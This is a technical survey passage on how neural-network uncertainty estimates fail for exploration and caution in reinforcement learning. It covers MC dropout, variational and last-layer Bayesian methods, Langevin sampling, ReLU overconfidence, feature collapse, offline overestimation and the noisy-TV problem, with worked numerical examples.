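Dropout is a common training technique that sets each unit's output to zero at random, with a fixed probability called the dropout rate. It discourages a network from relying too much on any one unit, and designers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the trained network T times on the same input, each time with a new random selection of dropped units. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the model's uncertainty. They also add a constant to the variance for observation noise, but a novelty estimate should leave it out because that noise is aleatoric.

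The method needs no extra weights and no change to training. It requires T passes through the network instead of one, although they can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compares dropout with three other methods and lists the repeated passes as a drawback when many are needed.

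Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout in effect searches a restricted family of distributions for the closest approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. In this family, the weights leaving a unit are either all at their trained values or all zero. The argument puts no limit on how far the best member of the family is from the true posterior.

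Gal and Ghahramani also tested dropout in reinforcement learning. A simulated agent with nine "eyes" moved around a plane, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and one random pass through the network per decision, it reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training after an initial random phase, while an ε-greedy agent took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still sampling random moves, whereas the ε-greedy agent had by then stopped exploring.

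### A spread that ignores the amount of data

A posterior would have removed most of that randomness by then. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout cannot do this in general, and Osband and colleagues later corrected his derivation. The simplest case has one weight θ and a dropout rate of one half, so the model outputs either 0 or θ. If the observations average 4, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(4-0)^2 + \tfrac12(4-\theta)^2,$$

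plus a constant for the noise in the data. The minimum is at θ = 4. The trained model outputs 0 half the time and 4 the other half, with a standard deviation of 2, whether it saw 10 observations or 10,000. Its average output is 2, which is also wrong.

More units reduce the problem without curing it. If the model adds up d equal weights and keeps each with probability k, the standard deviation is the mean times

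$$\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{d\,k}}.$$

With 100 weights and a dropout rate of one half, the mean is 3.96 and the standard deviation is 0.40. That standard deviation happens to be close to the correct 0.32 for 10 observations, but it is 40 times too large for 10,000. The formula also makes the uncertainty depend on the size of the prediction. If an action's observed rewards are all zero, its standard deviation is zero even after a single try, so dropout in this model gives an explorer no reason to try the action again.

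Osband and colleagues prove more generally that, for any network with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Their proof also keeps the penalty on large weights fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani let it shrink as the dataset grows. Shrinking the penalty doesn't fix the problem in the linear example, because the ratio of spread to mean in that model is the same for every penalty.

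Suppose one lever pays off half the time and another slightly more often. Osband and colleagues show that an agent using dropout for Thompson sampling keeps choosing the worse lever at some minimum rate forever, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. With suitable posterior approximations, regret grows only logarithmically. In their grid problem, where reward requires a long run of correct moves, dropout failed on large grids even after they tuned the dropout rate and tried keeping the same units dropped for a whole episode.

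### Learning the dropout rate

A natural fix is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that the rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they learn it by gradient descent along with the weights. Each unit is either dropped (0) or kept (1), so the training error for any particular draw has no usable gradient with respect to the rate. They therefore replace the zeros and ones with random numbers that are usually very close to 0 or 1 and vary smoothly with the rate.

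For N observations, K units and a dropout rate q, the objective is, apart from the weight penalty,

$$\text{(total prediction loss)} - K\,\mathcal H(q), \qquad \mathcal H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The entropy term pulls the rate towards one half. The prediction loss pulls it towards zero, and its pull grows with N.

In the one-weight example, dropping the weight causes an error of 4, which costs 8 units of loss per observation. The best rate satisfies 8N = ln((1−q)/q), which gives q = 1/(1 + e^(8N)). After 10 observations the rate is about 10^−35 and the model is practically certain. With 100 weights, each dropped unit changes the output by much less, and the objective has to be solved numerically. The standard deviations come out as follows:

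| Observations | Exact posterior | Fixed rate ½, 100 weights | Learned rate, 1 weight | Learned rate, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | below 10^−16 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.40 | practically 0 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.40 | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.40 | practically 0 | below 10^−17 |

Learning the dropout rate answers the objection that dropout ignores the amount of data, but the resulting spread shrinks incorrectly as data accumulates. With 100 weights, it is more than six times too large at 1,000 observations, roughly right at 10,000, and effectively zero at 100,000. An agent relying on it would therefore explore too much at first and later stop exploring altogether. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference or on how quickly it improves.

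In the experiments in *Concrete Dropout*, learned dropout rates fell as the amount of data grew, as intended. On noisy points along a straight line, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units learned rates near 0.5 from 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 from 10,000. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, the learned rate fell from episode to episode, and the agent matched the reward of an earlier one whose designers had searched for a good fixed rate. Learning the rate avoids that search, but equal reward isn't evidence that the uncertainty estimates were accurate.

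### A separate distribution for every weight

Dropout is a special case of variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. A more common choice gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\bigl[\ln p(D|w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

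where q is the approximation and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second keeps the approximation near the prior. Gal and Ghahramani note that this doubles the number of parameters and takes longer to converge. Unlike plain dropout, it lets the variances shrink as data arrive.

The added assumption that the weights are independent can hide novelty. Suppose the value of a state is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. Both weights have prior variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and both features were present in all 100 observations. The data determine the sum of the weights but barely constrain how it is divided between them, so in the exact posterior a high w₁ goes with a low w₂. The best independent approximation can't represent this correlation and gives each weight a variance of 1/101.

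| State | Exact standard deviation | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, seen 100 times | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| First feature only, never seen | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The approximation rates the new state as *more* familiar than the one the agent has seen 100 times, so a caution penalty based on it would push the agent towards the new state. This happens even in a linear model with the correct noise and prior. More computation would not help, because the approximation's optimum is itself wrong.

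Value learning adds another difficulty that would remain even if the inference at each step were exact. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward and no discounting, so both have the same value, and the agent knows B's value only to within a standard deviation of 3. Variational methods commonly train the estimate for A by minimizing the squared difference between a random draw of A's value and an independent draw of B's. If the means agree, the expected loss is σ² + 9, where σ is the standard deviation at A. This is smallest at σ = 0, so training makes the agent certain about A when it should be as unsure as it is about B. Osband and colleagues found the same loss in most variational methods for reinforcement learning. One of these, NoisyNet, which learns how much noise to add to each weight, did as badly as dropout on their large grids. Their ensemble avoids the problem because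 each member trains on its own value target.

### Between two clusters of data

An agent may know two rooms well without having visited the corridor between them. A good posterior would be certain about the rooms and uncertain about the corridor. Foong et al. (2019) prove that both dropout and independent normal distributions over the weights give pathological uncertainty estimates in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These approximations can fail to give high uncertainty between separate clusters of data while fitting the clusters confidently.

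With dropout on the hidden units, the variance of the output is a sum with one term per unit, each proportional to the square of that unit's output. Along a straight line through the input space, a squared ReLU output is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight segment between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance is too. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in both rooms, it therefore can't exceed 0.1 anywhere on the straight line between them, regardless of the weights or the dropout rate.

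This proof does not cover deeper networks. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the data. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible, and with a small Bayesian network whose weights they drew using a long-running sampler. Such a sampler approaches the posterior as the run gets longer but is usually impractical for large networks.

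Both references became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's uncertainty stayed almost constant, and was sometimes lower away from the data than on it. A two-dimensional test with a hole in the data gave the same pattern. The dropout network, trained on 10,000 points, made large errors in the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different random starting weights, the uncertainty looked more like that of the references, and closer still with dropout switched off.

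The comparison is limited because the sampled network and the dropout network used different activation functions and so had different priors. The sampled network is also an imperfect reference, since its uncertainty in the region with data hardly changed when the noise quadrupled, whereas the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects dropout entirely. But the failure in the gap agrees with the theorem for shallow networks, and a designer can easily check for it by leaving a similar gap in their own data.

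### Exact regression on the last layer

Another way to simplify the problem is to be Bayesian only about the last layer. The rest of the network turns a state into a list of features φ, and the value of each action is a weighted sum of them. If the features are fixed, the posterior of these last weights has an exact formula. For prior variance λ, noise variance σ² and a matrix Φ with one row of features per observation, the variance of the predicted value is

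$$\phi^\top\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\Bigr)^{-1}\phi .$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues used a similar calculation in their Atari agent. An agent can also draw last-layer weights from the posterior and act on them. With 512 features, the matrix for each action has 262,144 entries, and adding one observation takes on the order of that many operations. Because the features change during training, the program must periodically rebuild the matrices from stored data.

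The drawback is that the formula assumes the features are right. Suppose λ = σ² = 1 and the agent has tried an action 99 times in a state with features (1, 0). The standard deviation of its value is then 0.10. A new state with features (0, 1) correctly gets a standard deviation of 1. But if the earlier layers map a new state to (1, 0), it also gets 0.10, because the formula can't distinguish it from the familiar one. Networks learn features that help predict past rewards, so training does little to preserve a distinction that has not mattered yet. The formula also treats the value targets as independent noisy observations, although they are partly the network's own estimates.

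### Sampling with noisy gradients

Langevin sampling doesn't restrict the shape of the posterior in this way. It trains all the weights by gradient descent but adds random noise to every step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi .$$

Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh list of standard normal random numbers, and U(w) is the negative logarithm of p(D|w)p(w). The gradient moves the weights towards good fits, and the noise moves them away. With a small step size and a long enough run, the sampled weights are approximately draws from the posterior. The integral doesn't affect the gradient, so there is no need to compute it. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, but estimating the gradient from a small batch of data adds extra noise.

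In the one-weight example with 10 observations and η = 0.01, the sampler settles at a standard deviation of 0.324, close to the exact 0.316. With 10,000 observations, the same step size makes the sampler diverge because each step overshoots by more than the last. With η reduced to 0.00001, it settles again, at a standard deviation of 0.0103, compared with the exact 0.0100.

Small steps make sampling slow for weights that the data barely constrain. Suppose a second weight has not influenced any observation, so its posterior is still the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.00001, runs started from the same point differ by only 0.14 in this weight after 1,000 steps, and the influence of the starting point takes about 230,000 steps to fall to a tenth. The sampler therefore reaches the right answer quickly for familiar situations but slowly for unfamiliar ones. A run that stops early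 misses novelty, unless the designer starts separate runs from random draws of the prior.

Langevin sampling has a proven regret bound when values are linear in known features. The function U is then convex, and one can calculate how many steps the sampler needs. The bound doesn't extend to deep networks, where U can have many separate minima and a run may stay near one of them for any practical number of steps.

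### The prior and the model

Even an exact posterior depends on the assumptions used to compute it, and these matter most when data are few. For the lever that paid nothing in 20 pulls, a uniform prior left a 5 percent chance that the probability of a payoff was above 0.13. If the prior instead resembled 99 earlier pulls with no payoff, there would be a 5 percent chance that the probability was above 0.025. Both calculations are correct, and their results would nearly agree after thousands more pulls, but an agent needs its novelty estimate long before then.

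Designers usually set a network's prior on its weights, and few know which functions that prior favours. The activation function alone can change which ones it favours. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the uncertainty of their ReLU networks kept growing beyond the end of the data. The uncertainty of their networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off, stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani had to magnify it to make it visible. The RND variant of Zanger and colleagues, which draws from an exact posterior in the infinite-width limit, depends on its architecture in the same way. Osband and colleagues add that even if a designer knew how to express prior knowledge as a distribution over weights, that distribution might conflict with the starting weights that training needs. They report that variational methods in reinforcement learning typically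 give the prior very little effect, or none.

The model can also exclude the truth. Suppose an agent's model assigns the same value to every room in a building, and the values observed over 10,000 visits to nine of the rooms average 4. With noise of variance 1, the exact posterior for the tenth room has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If that room contains an open lift shaft, the agent still walks in, confident that the room is worth about 4. For the same reason, the bar owner's KWIK learner predicted a quiet evening when Ben came in.

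## Confidence far from the training data

A neural network produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training determines the output only near that data, and farther away the output depends on how the architecture extrapolates. With the most common architectures, confidence can increase with distance from the data. Several kinds of novelty estimate share this weakness because they use the same architectures.

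### Why certainty grows with distance

The points where units switch on or off divide the input space of a ReLU network into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the output is a single linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) applied this to classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A straight line running outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score of each class changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. Softmax turns score gaps into probabilities, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

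If the scores of two classes differ by 0.5 at distance 1, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. If the difference grows in proportion to distance, it is 5 at distance 10, and the confidence is 0.993, even if the training set has no data at that distance.

The theorem holds for almost every direction. It assumes that no two classes have the same linear part within a region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates this. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only moves the overconfidence farther out. With a divisor of 10, confidence in the example still reaches 0.993 at distance 100.

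The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, such as unclipped measurements of speed or force. It doesn't apply directly to camera images, because their pixel values are bounded. Charpentier and colleagues note that the policies of two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, are provably overconfident in extreme states when they use standard ReLU networks. A value network has no softmax, but its output also changes linearly in extreme states, so the estimated value can rise without limit.

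### When all the members extrapolate alike

Networks can agree far from their training data, so disagreement between them doesn't always reveal the problem. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added inside each unit), multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. If every member of an ensemble outputs 2 at input 1, they all output 200 at input 100, and their disagreement is zero. Likewise, if RND's predictor matches its random target exactly at 1, it also matches it at 100.

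Real networks never fit perfectly, but the small disagreements this leaves between ensemble members don't help much. If predictions scale with the input, members that range from 1.99 to 2.01 at input 1 range from 199 to 201 at input 100. The spread grows a hundredfold, but so does the predicted value, and subtracting a few points from 200 won't deter a cautious agent.

Bias terms leave more room for disagreement. One member might compute 2x and another x + 1. Both give 2 at input 1, but at input 100 they give 200 and 101. A second data point, such as the value 4 at input 2, rules out x + 1. But a member with a unit that switches on between the two points can still fit both and differ from 2x elsewhere, as x + 1 + 2·max(0, x − 1.5) does, giving 298 at input 100. Training does not ensure that the members differ in this way.

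Adding a fixed random prior function to each member changes nothing along this line if the prior is also a ReLU network without bias terms, because the sum still scales with the input. A prior with a different shape helps. Suppose the priors of two members level off, one going from 0.5 at input 1 to 1 at input 100, and the other from −0.5 to −1. To fit the value 2 at input 1, the trained parts must contribute 1.5 and 2.5, which grow to 150 and 250 at input 100. The members then predict totals of 151 and 249 there, a strong disagreement.

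Clipping the observations, as RND does at 5 standard deviations, stops the outputs from growing indefinitely. But sensor readings of (6, 600) and (600, 6) both become (5, 5). If the agent has often seen (5.5, 7), which also becomes (5, 5), both extreme readings look familiar.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, found a similar failure in 12-layer classifiers trained on two groups of points in a plane. They mapped the classifiers' uncertainty across the rest of the plane. Ensembles and dropout gave high uncertainty near the boundary between the two classes but low uncertainty far away from both, including at a third group of points left out of training. According to Charpentier and colleagues, neither method is guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty in extreme states with a finite number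 of networks or samples.

### Density models and unfamiliar images

A density model learns which inputs are common, but it can still assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a network that computes exact probability densities for images. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house number photographs. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model assigned the unfamiliar images a higher probability by about 3,300 bits, a factor of roughly 10^994.

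Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, the type of model that Ostrovski and colleagues used for pseudo-counts, showed the same pattern. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. Images of a single colour received the highest probability, at 0.589 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the two collections have similar average pixel values but the house numbers vary less, so they sit near the middle of the training distribution. In many dimensions, the image with the highest density can look nothing like the data. For example, a model with 3,072 independent standard normal variables has its highest density where every variable is zero. The density there is about e^1536 times that at a typical sample, yet the model would practically never generate a sample close to that point.

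An agent that treats high probability as a sign of familiarity would therefore make serious errors. This problem affects pseudo-counts less directly, because they depend on how much one update raises the probability, not on how high it already is. For a 3,072-value image, a rise of 0.001 bits per pixel value multiplies the probability by 8.4, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.13. A pseudo-count of 100 requires a rise of about 0.000005 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues did not measure how much one update changes the probability, and the gap of 1.075 bits between the two collections doesn't determine it. Their result is still concerning, because a model that already predicts a simple new screen well may have little left to learn from it. The designer can check for this by computing pseudo-counts for images that the agent has certainly never seen.

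### New inputs with old features

A network can also map new inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. As with exact regression on the last layer, no variance or count based on those features can then tell the inputs apart. The elliptical bonuses in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) carry the same risk because they are computed from a language model's representations. RND avoids this particular cause if its networks take the raw observation as input, because training on rewards doesn't shape their features.

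Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process (a Bayesian regression method based on a kernel) on top of a network's features. They show that the usual training objective encourages these features to collapse. Once the model fits the data, the remaining penalty is the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training points. For two points with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k². It falls from 0.75 at k = 0.5 to about 0.02 at k = 0.99, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the points' features together. In a two-dimensional test, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line and placed a point far from both classes on top of one of them.

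They then trained deep kernel models on CIFAR-10 and measured how often a random SVHN image received higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. One model scored 0.498, no better than chance, even though it classified 93.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a constraint that keeps different inputs apart, the same method scored 0.959. The constraint also raised a second method's score from 0.876 to 0.958.

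The constraint may not explain all of the improvement, because the constrained models also used a different network, with residual connections that add each block's input to its output. In a separate test on the same two image collections, Liu and colleagues used a residual network with a Gaussian process but no constraint. It scored 0.976 on a related measure of detection, and adding the constraint raised the score to 0.990. Residual connections alone may therefore prevent much of the collapse.

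### Selecting the overestimates

Reinforcement learning makes extrapolation errors worse by selecting the action with the highest estimated value. Consider ten actions that all have a true value of 0. The data cover one action well, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and cover the other nine poorly, with independent standard errors of 1. An agent that picks the highest estimate picks one of the nine more than 99 percent of the time, and that estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one creates a bias. The value target then passes the error back to earlier states. If the same overestimate occurs at every later step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error builds up to nearly 150.

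*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) isolated this effect with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents trained simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Only the controlling agent could test its overestimates by acting on them. Training on an expert's data didn't help either, because the agent soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, for which it extrapolated higher values.

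Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the errors on fixed datasets by comparing the value each method predicted for its own policy with the value the policy achieved. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value for the minimum over ensembles of three sizes and for their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL).

| Hopping-robot data | 2 networks | 10 networks | 20 networks | CQL |
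|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-quality policy | 26 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 885,000 | −7 |
| Mixture of policies | 15 million | 8,920 | 2,470 | −11 |
| Medium and expert policies | 3.7 million | 320,000 | 24,050 | −43 |

Larger ensembles did better here, but even the minimum over 20 networks was far too high. The policy can learn to choose actions that every member overestimates. The comparison by Nikulin and colleagues showed that far larger ensembles can still work.

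CQL does not estimate novelty. It adds the following penalty to the training loss at each recorded state s:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The first term is close to the highest value of any action, so training pushes down the values of whichever actions look best. The second term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy stays at or below its true value if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly. The basic proof ignores sampling error, and they leave open a rigorous analysis for deep networks.

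CQL tends to underestimate values too much, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It also gives the agent no signal for when to ask for help. Kumar and colleagues argued that uncertainty estimates borrowed from exploration were not accurate enough for fixed datasets. Nikulin and colleagues got good results with RND in 2023, which shows that this view was too pessimistic, at least for simulated robots.

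### A Bayesian last layer

One inexpensive remedy for growing certainty is to keep the trained network and treat only its last layer as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse this for two classes. If the score difference has mean m and variance v, the confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

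Far from the data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so z settles at a finite value. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence stays below a limit that is less than 1. In the earlier example, with a score difference of 0.5 at distance 1, the result depends on the standard deviation there:

| Distance | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
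|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.992 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.9999999 |

The network can still be more confident far from the data than near it, because the limit is not one half. The limit also moves towards 1 as more data reduce the uncertainty about the last-layer weights. For value estimates, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at input 1 becomes a mean of 200 with a standard deviation of 10 at input 100. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 180, so a cautious agent would still go to input 100.

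Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on random noise images with all pixel values multiplied by 100. For a network that distinguishes two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9 to 50.6 percent. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3 to 76.4 percent. The test favoured the method because they had used noise images to choose the prior variance.

The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. With noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell to 17.4 percent for all ten CIFAR-10 classes but stayed at 99.9 percent for handwritten digits. A version that treated all layers as uncertain reduced confidence for digits to 55.6 percent.

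The last-layer method needs no retraining. Fitting it to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. Predictions for the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 without it and 151 with the all-layer version. But the method can't distinguish between inputs if feature collapse has removed the difference between them.

### Features that preserve distance

Liu and colleagues try to prevent collapse by keeping the distance between two inputs' features within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. Each residual block computes x + g(x), where g is the part the network learns. If g multiplies distances by at most α, where α < 1, it can't cancel the difference between two values of x. After B blocks, the distance between features is at least (1 − α)^B and at most (1 + α)^B times the distance between inputs.

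To limit stretching, the program rescales a weight matrix during training whenever its largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen bound. This takes little computation, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 10 blocks, the lower factor is about 0.001, so inputs 1,000 units apart may end up one unit apart.

Common implementations may not meet the condition. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals between layers, could stretch distances up to about 12-fold in trained networks, and they extended the constraint to this step. Even a perfect constraint preserves only distances between inputs, so it would not protect the robot at the edge of the table.

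### Variance that returns to the prior

Once the features preserve distance, the output layer has to use that distance to estimate uncertainty. A Gaussian process with a radial kernel does this. The similarity its kernel assigns to two points falls to zero as they move apart, so far from all data the model's uncertainty approaches its level before training. With one noise-free training point, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at distance d is 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0.22 at distance 0.5, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3.

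The tangent kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms can give zero posterior variance far from the training data. If x has a similarity of 1 to itself, it has a similarity of 100 to 100x, and 100x has a similarity of 10,000 to itself. After training on x, the posterior variance at 100x is 10,000 − 100²/1 = 0. The exact Bayesian version of RND from 2026 has the same problem if it uses such a network.

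An exact Gaussian process needs on the order of n³ operations for n data points, or about 10^14 for 50,000 images. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation with an approximation that uses 1,024 random features. Their model took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for a plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. But with a fixed number of features, the model is a linear regression, and its uncertainty vanishes everywhere given enough data. In a test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, its uncertainty in a region without data was wide after training on 1,000 points, but after a million, fewer than reinforcement learning agents often collect, it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty where there were data.

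Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead summarise the data with a small set of learned representative points, which keeps the variance high for inputs far from the data. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3 percent slower than an ordinary classifier.

Far from the training data, the predicted value and its variance both return to the prior, which can mislead a cautious reinforcement learning agent. Suppose the familiar states in a task with frequent penalties have values around −50, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a completely unfamiliar state, the mean minus two standard deviations is −2, so the agent prefers that state to the familiar ones. To avoid this, the designer has to set the prior mean below the familiar values or make the uncertainty penalty large enough to outweigh the difference.

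## Randomness mistaken for novelty

An agent that earns a bonus for its prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static. It can never predict the next frame, so the bonus never fades, and the agent has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The bonus treats randomness as novelty, and more experience doesn't correct this because the errors come from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself.

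In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) criticised his own earlier design, which rewarded a controller whenever its world model failed to predict the next input. He pointed out that in a partly random environment, the controller would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts. He proposed rewarding changes in the model's reliability instead. In an artificial world with 100 states, some of them random, this reduced the model's error on the predictable parts up to ten times faster than random search.

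*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes the screen of white noise and the opposite case, an agent that always stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and there is nothing to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated 3D maze and found that it drastically slowed an agent driven by prediction errors.

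### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose an outcome y has mean μ and variance σ², and the agent predicts it with a number m computed from past data. Averaged over new outcomes and over the datasets the agent might have collected, the squared error is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(y-m)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \bigl(\mathbb E[m]-\mu\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m).$$

The first term is the noise in the outcome. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all those datasets. The third is the variance of the prediction across datasets. More data reduces the variance and may reduce the bias, but does not reduce the noise.

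When an agent predicts flips of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, even the best prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25. This error is the noise, and more flips do not reduce it. If the agent estimates the mean from n flips, its estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.25/n. After 100 flips the variance is 0.0025 and the total error is 0.2525, so noise makes up 99 percent of the error. If the agent instead always predicted 0.7, its squared bias would add 0.04 to the noise. Disagreement within an ensemble estimates only the variance, so it misses any bias that all members share.

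The total error makes a poor bonus because the noise accumulates. Suppose a new room gives an error of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later one. The errors from all visits total less than 2. The coin gives an average error of 0.25 per flip, so it reaches 2 in about eight flips, and flipping it forever gives a total bonus of 25 with a discount factor of 0.99. Measuring surprise by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability doesn't help because, as Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study, the average bonus under a perfect model is then the entropy of the transition, which is 0.69 per flip for the coin. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists this confusion of the two uncertainties among the weaknesses of prediction-error bonuses.

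### When every observation is new

RND was supposed to avoid the problem because copying a fixed random target involves no chance. OpenAI, which developed RND, announced that this design made it "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

The design removes the noise term, but every frame of static is a new observation, so the novelty never runs out even though the agent isn't predicting anything random. Exact visit counts fail here, as they do with camera images, because observations almost never repeat. A television with ten fixed pictures would be comparatively harmless, because after 1,000 frames the agent would have seen each picture about 100 times and a bonus of 1/√N would have fallen to 0.1.

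RND can generalise from one frame of static to the next, but only to a limited extent. Suppose each frame has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to every other frame. In the exact Bayesian version of RND, the variance at a new frame after training on n others is

$$1-\frac{0.64\,n}{0.2+0.8\,n},$$

which is 0.36 after one frame, 0.22 after ten and 0.20 after a thousand. It never falls below 0.2, because the old frames contain no information about what is peculiar to the new one. In reality the similarities vary a little, and a network can use these differences to learn more about the random target, but with thousands of pixels this takes a great many frames. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) makes the same point about RND and similar methods. If the noise is diffuse enough, the predictor may never learn its function well, and the agent can stay stuck.

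Whether a count is vulnerable to randomness depends on what it counts. A count of the agent's position ignores the screen, but someone has to know that the position matters and the screen doesn't.

### Noise the agent can switch on

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish between a television that is already on and one the agent controls with a remote. If the noise were the same everywhere, it would add the same amount to every bonus and favour no place. A television in one room attracts the agent to that room. With a remote control, the agent can produce noise without going anywhere.

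The inverse dynamics features method trains a network to infer which action the agent took between two observations, then measures prediction errors only in the features that this network learned. A television that plays by itself carries no information about the agent's actions, so these features can leave it out. If the agent has a remote control, the picture depends on its actions, and the large-scale study found that the method was vulnerable to such a television.

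Atari experiments often add randomness through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. These repeats happen regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can't seek them out. Good results with sticky actions, such as those of RND, therefore don't show that a method can resist randomness the agent can trigger, such as a remote control that switches a TV to random channels.

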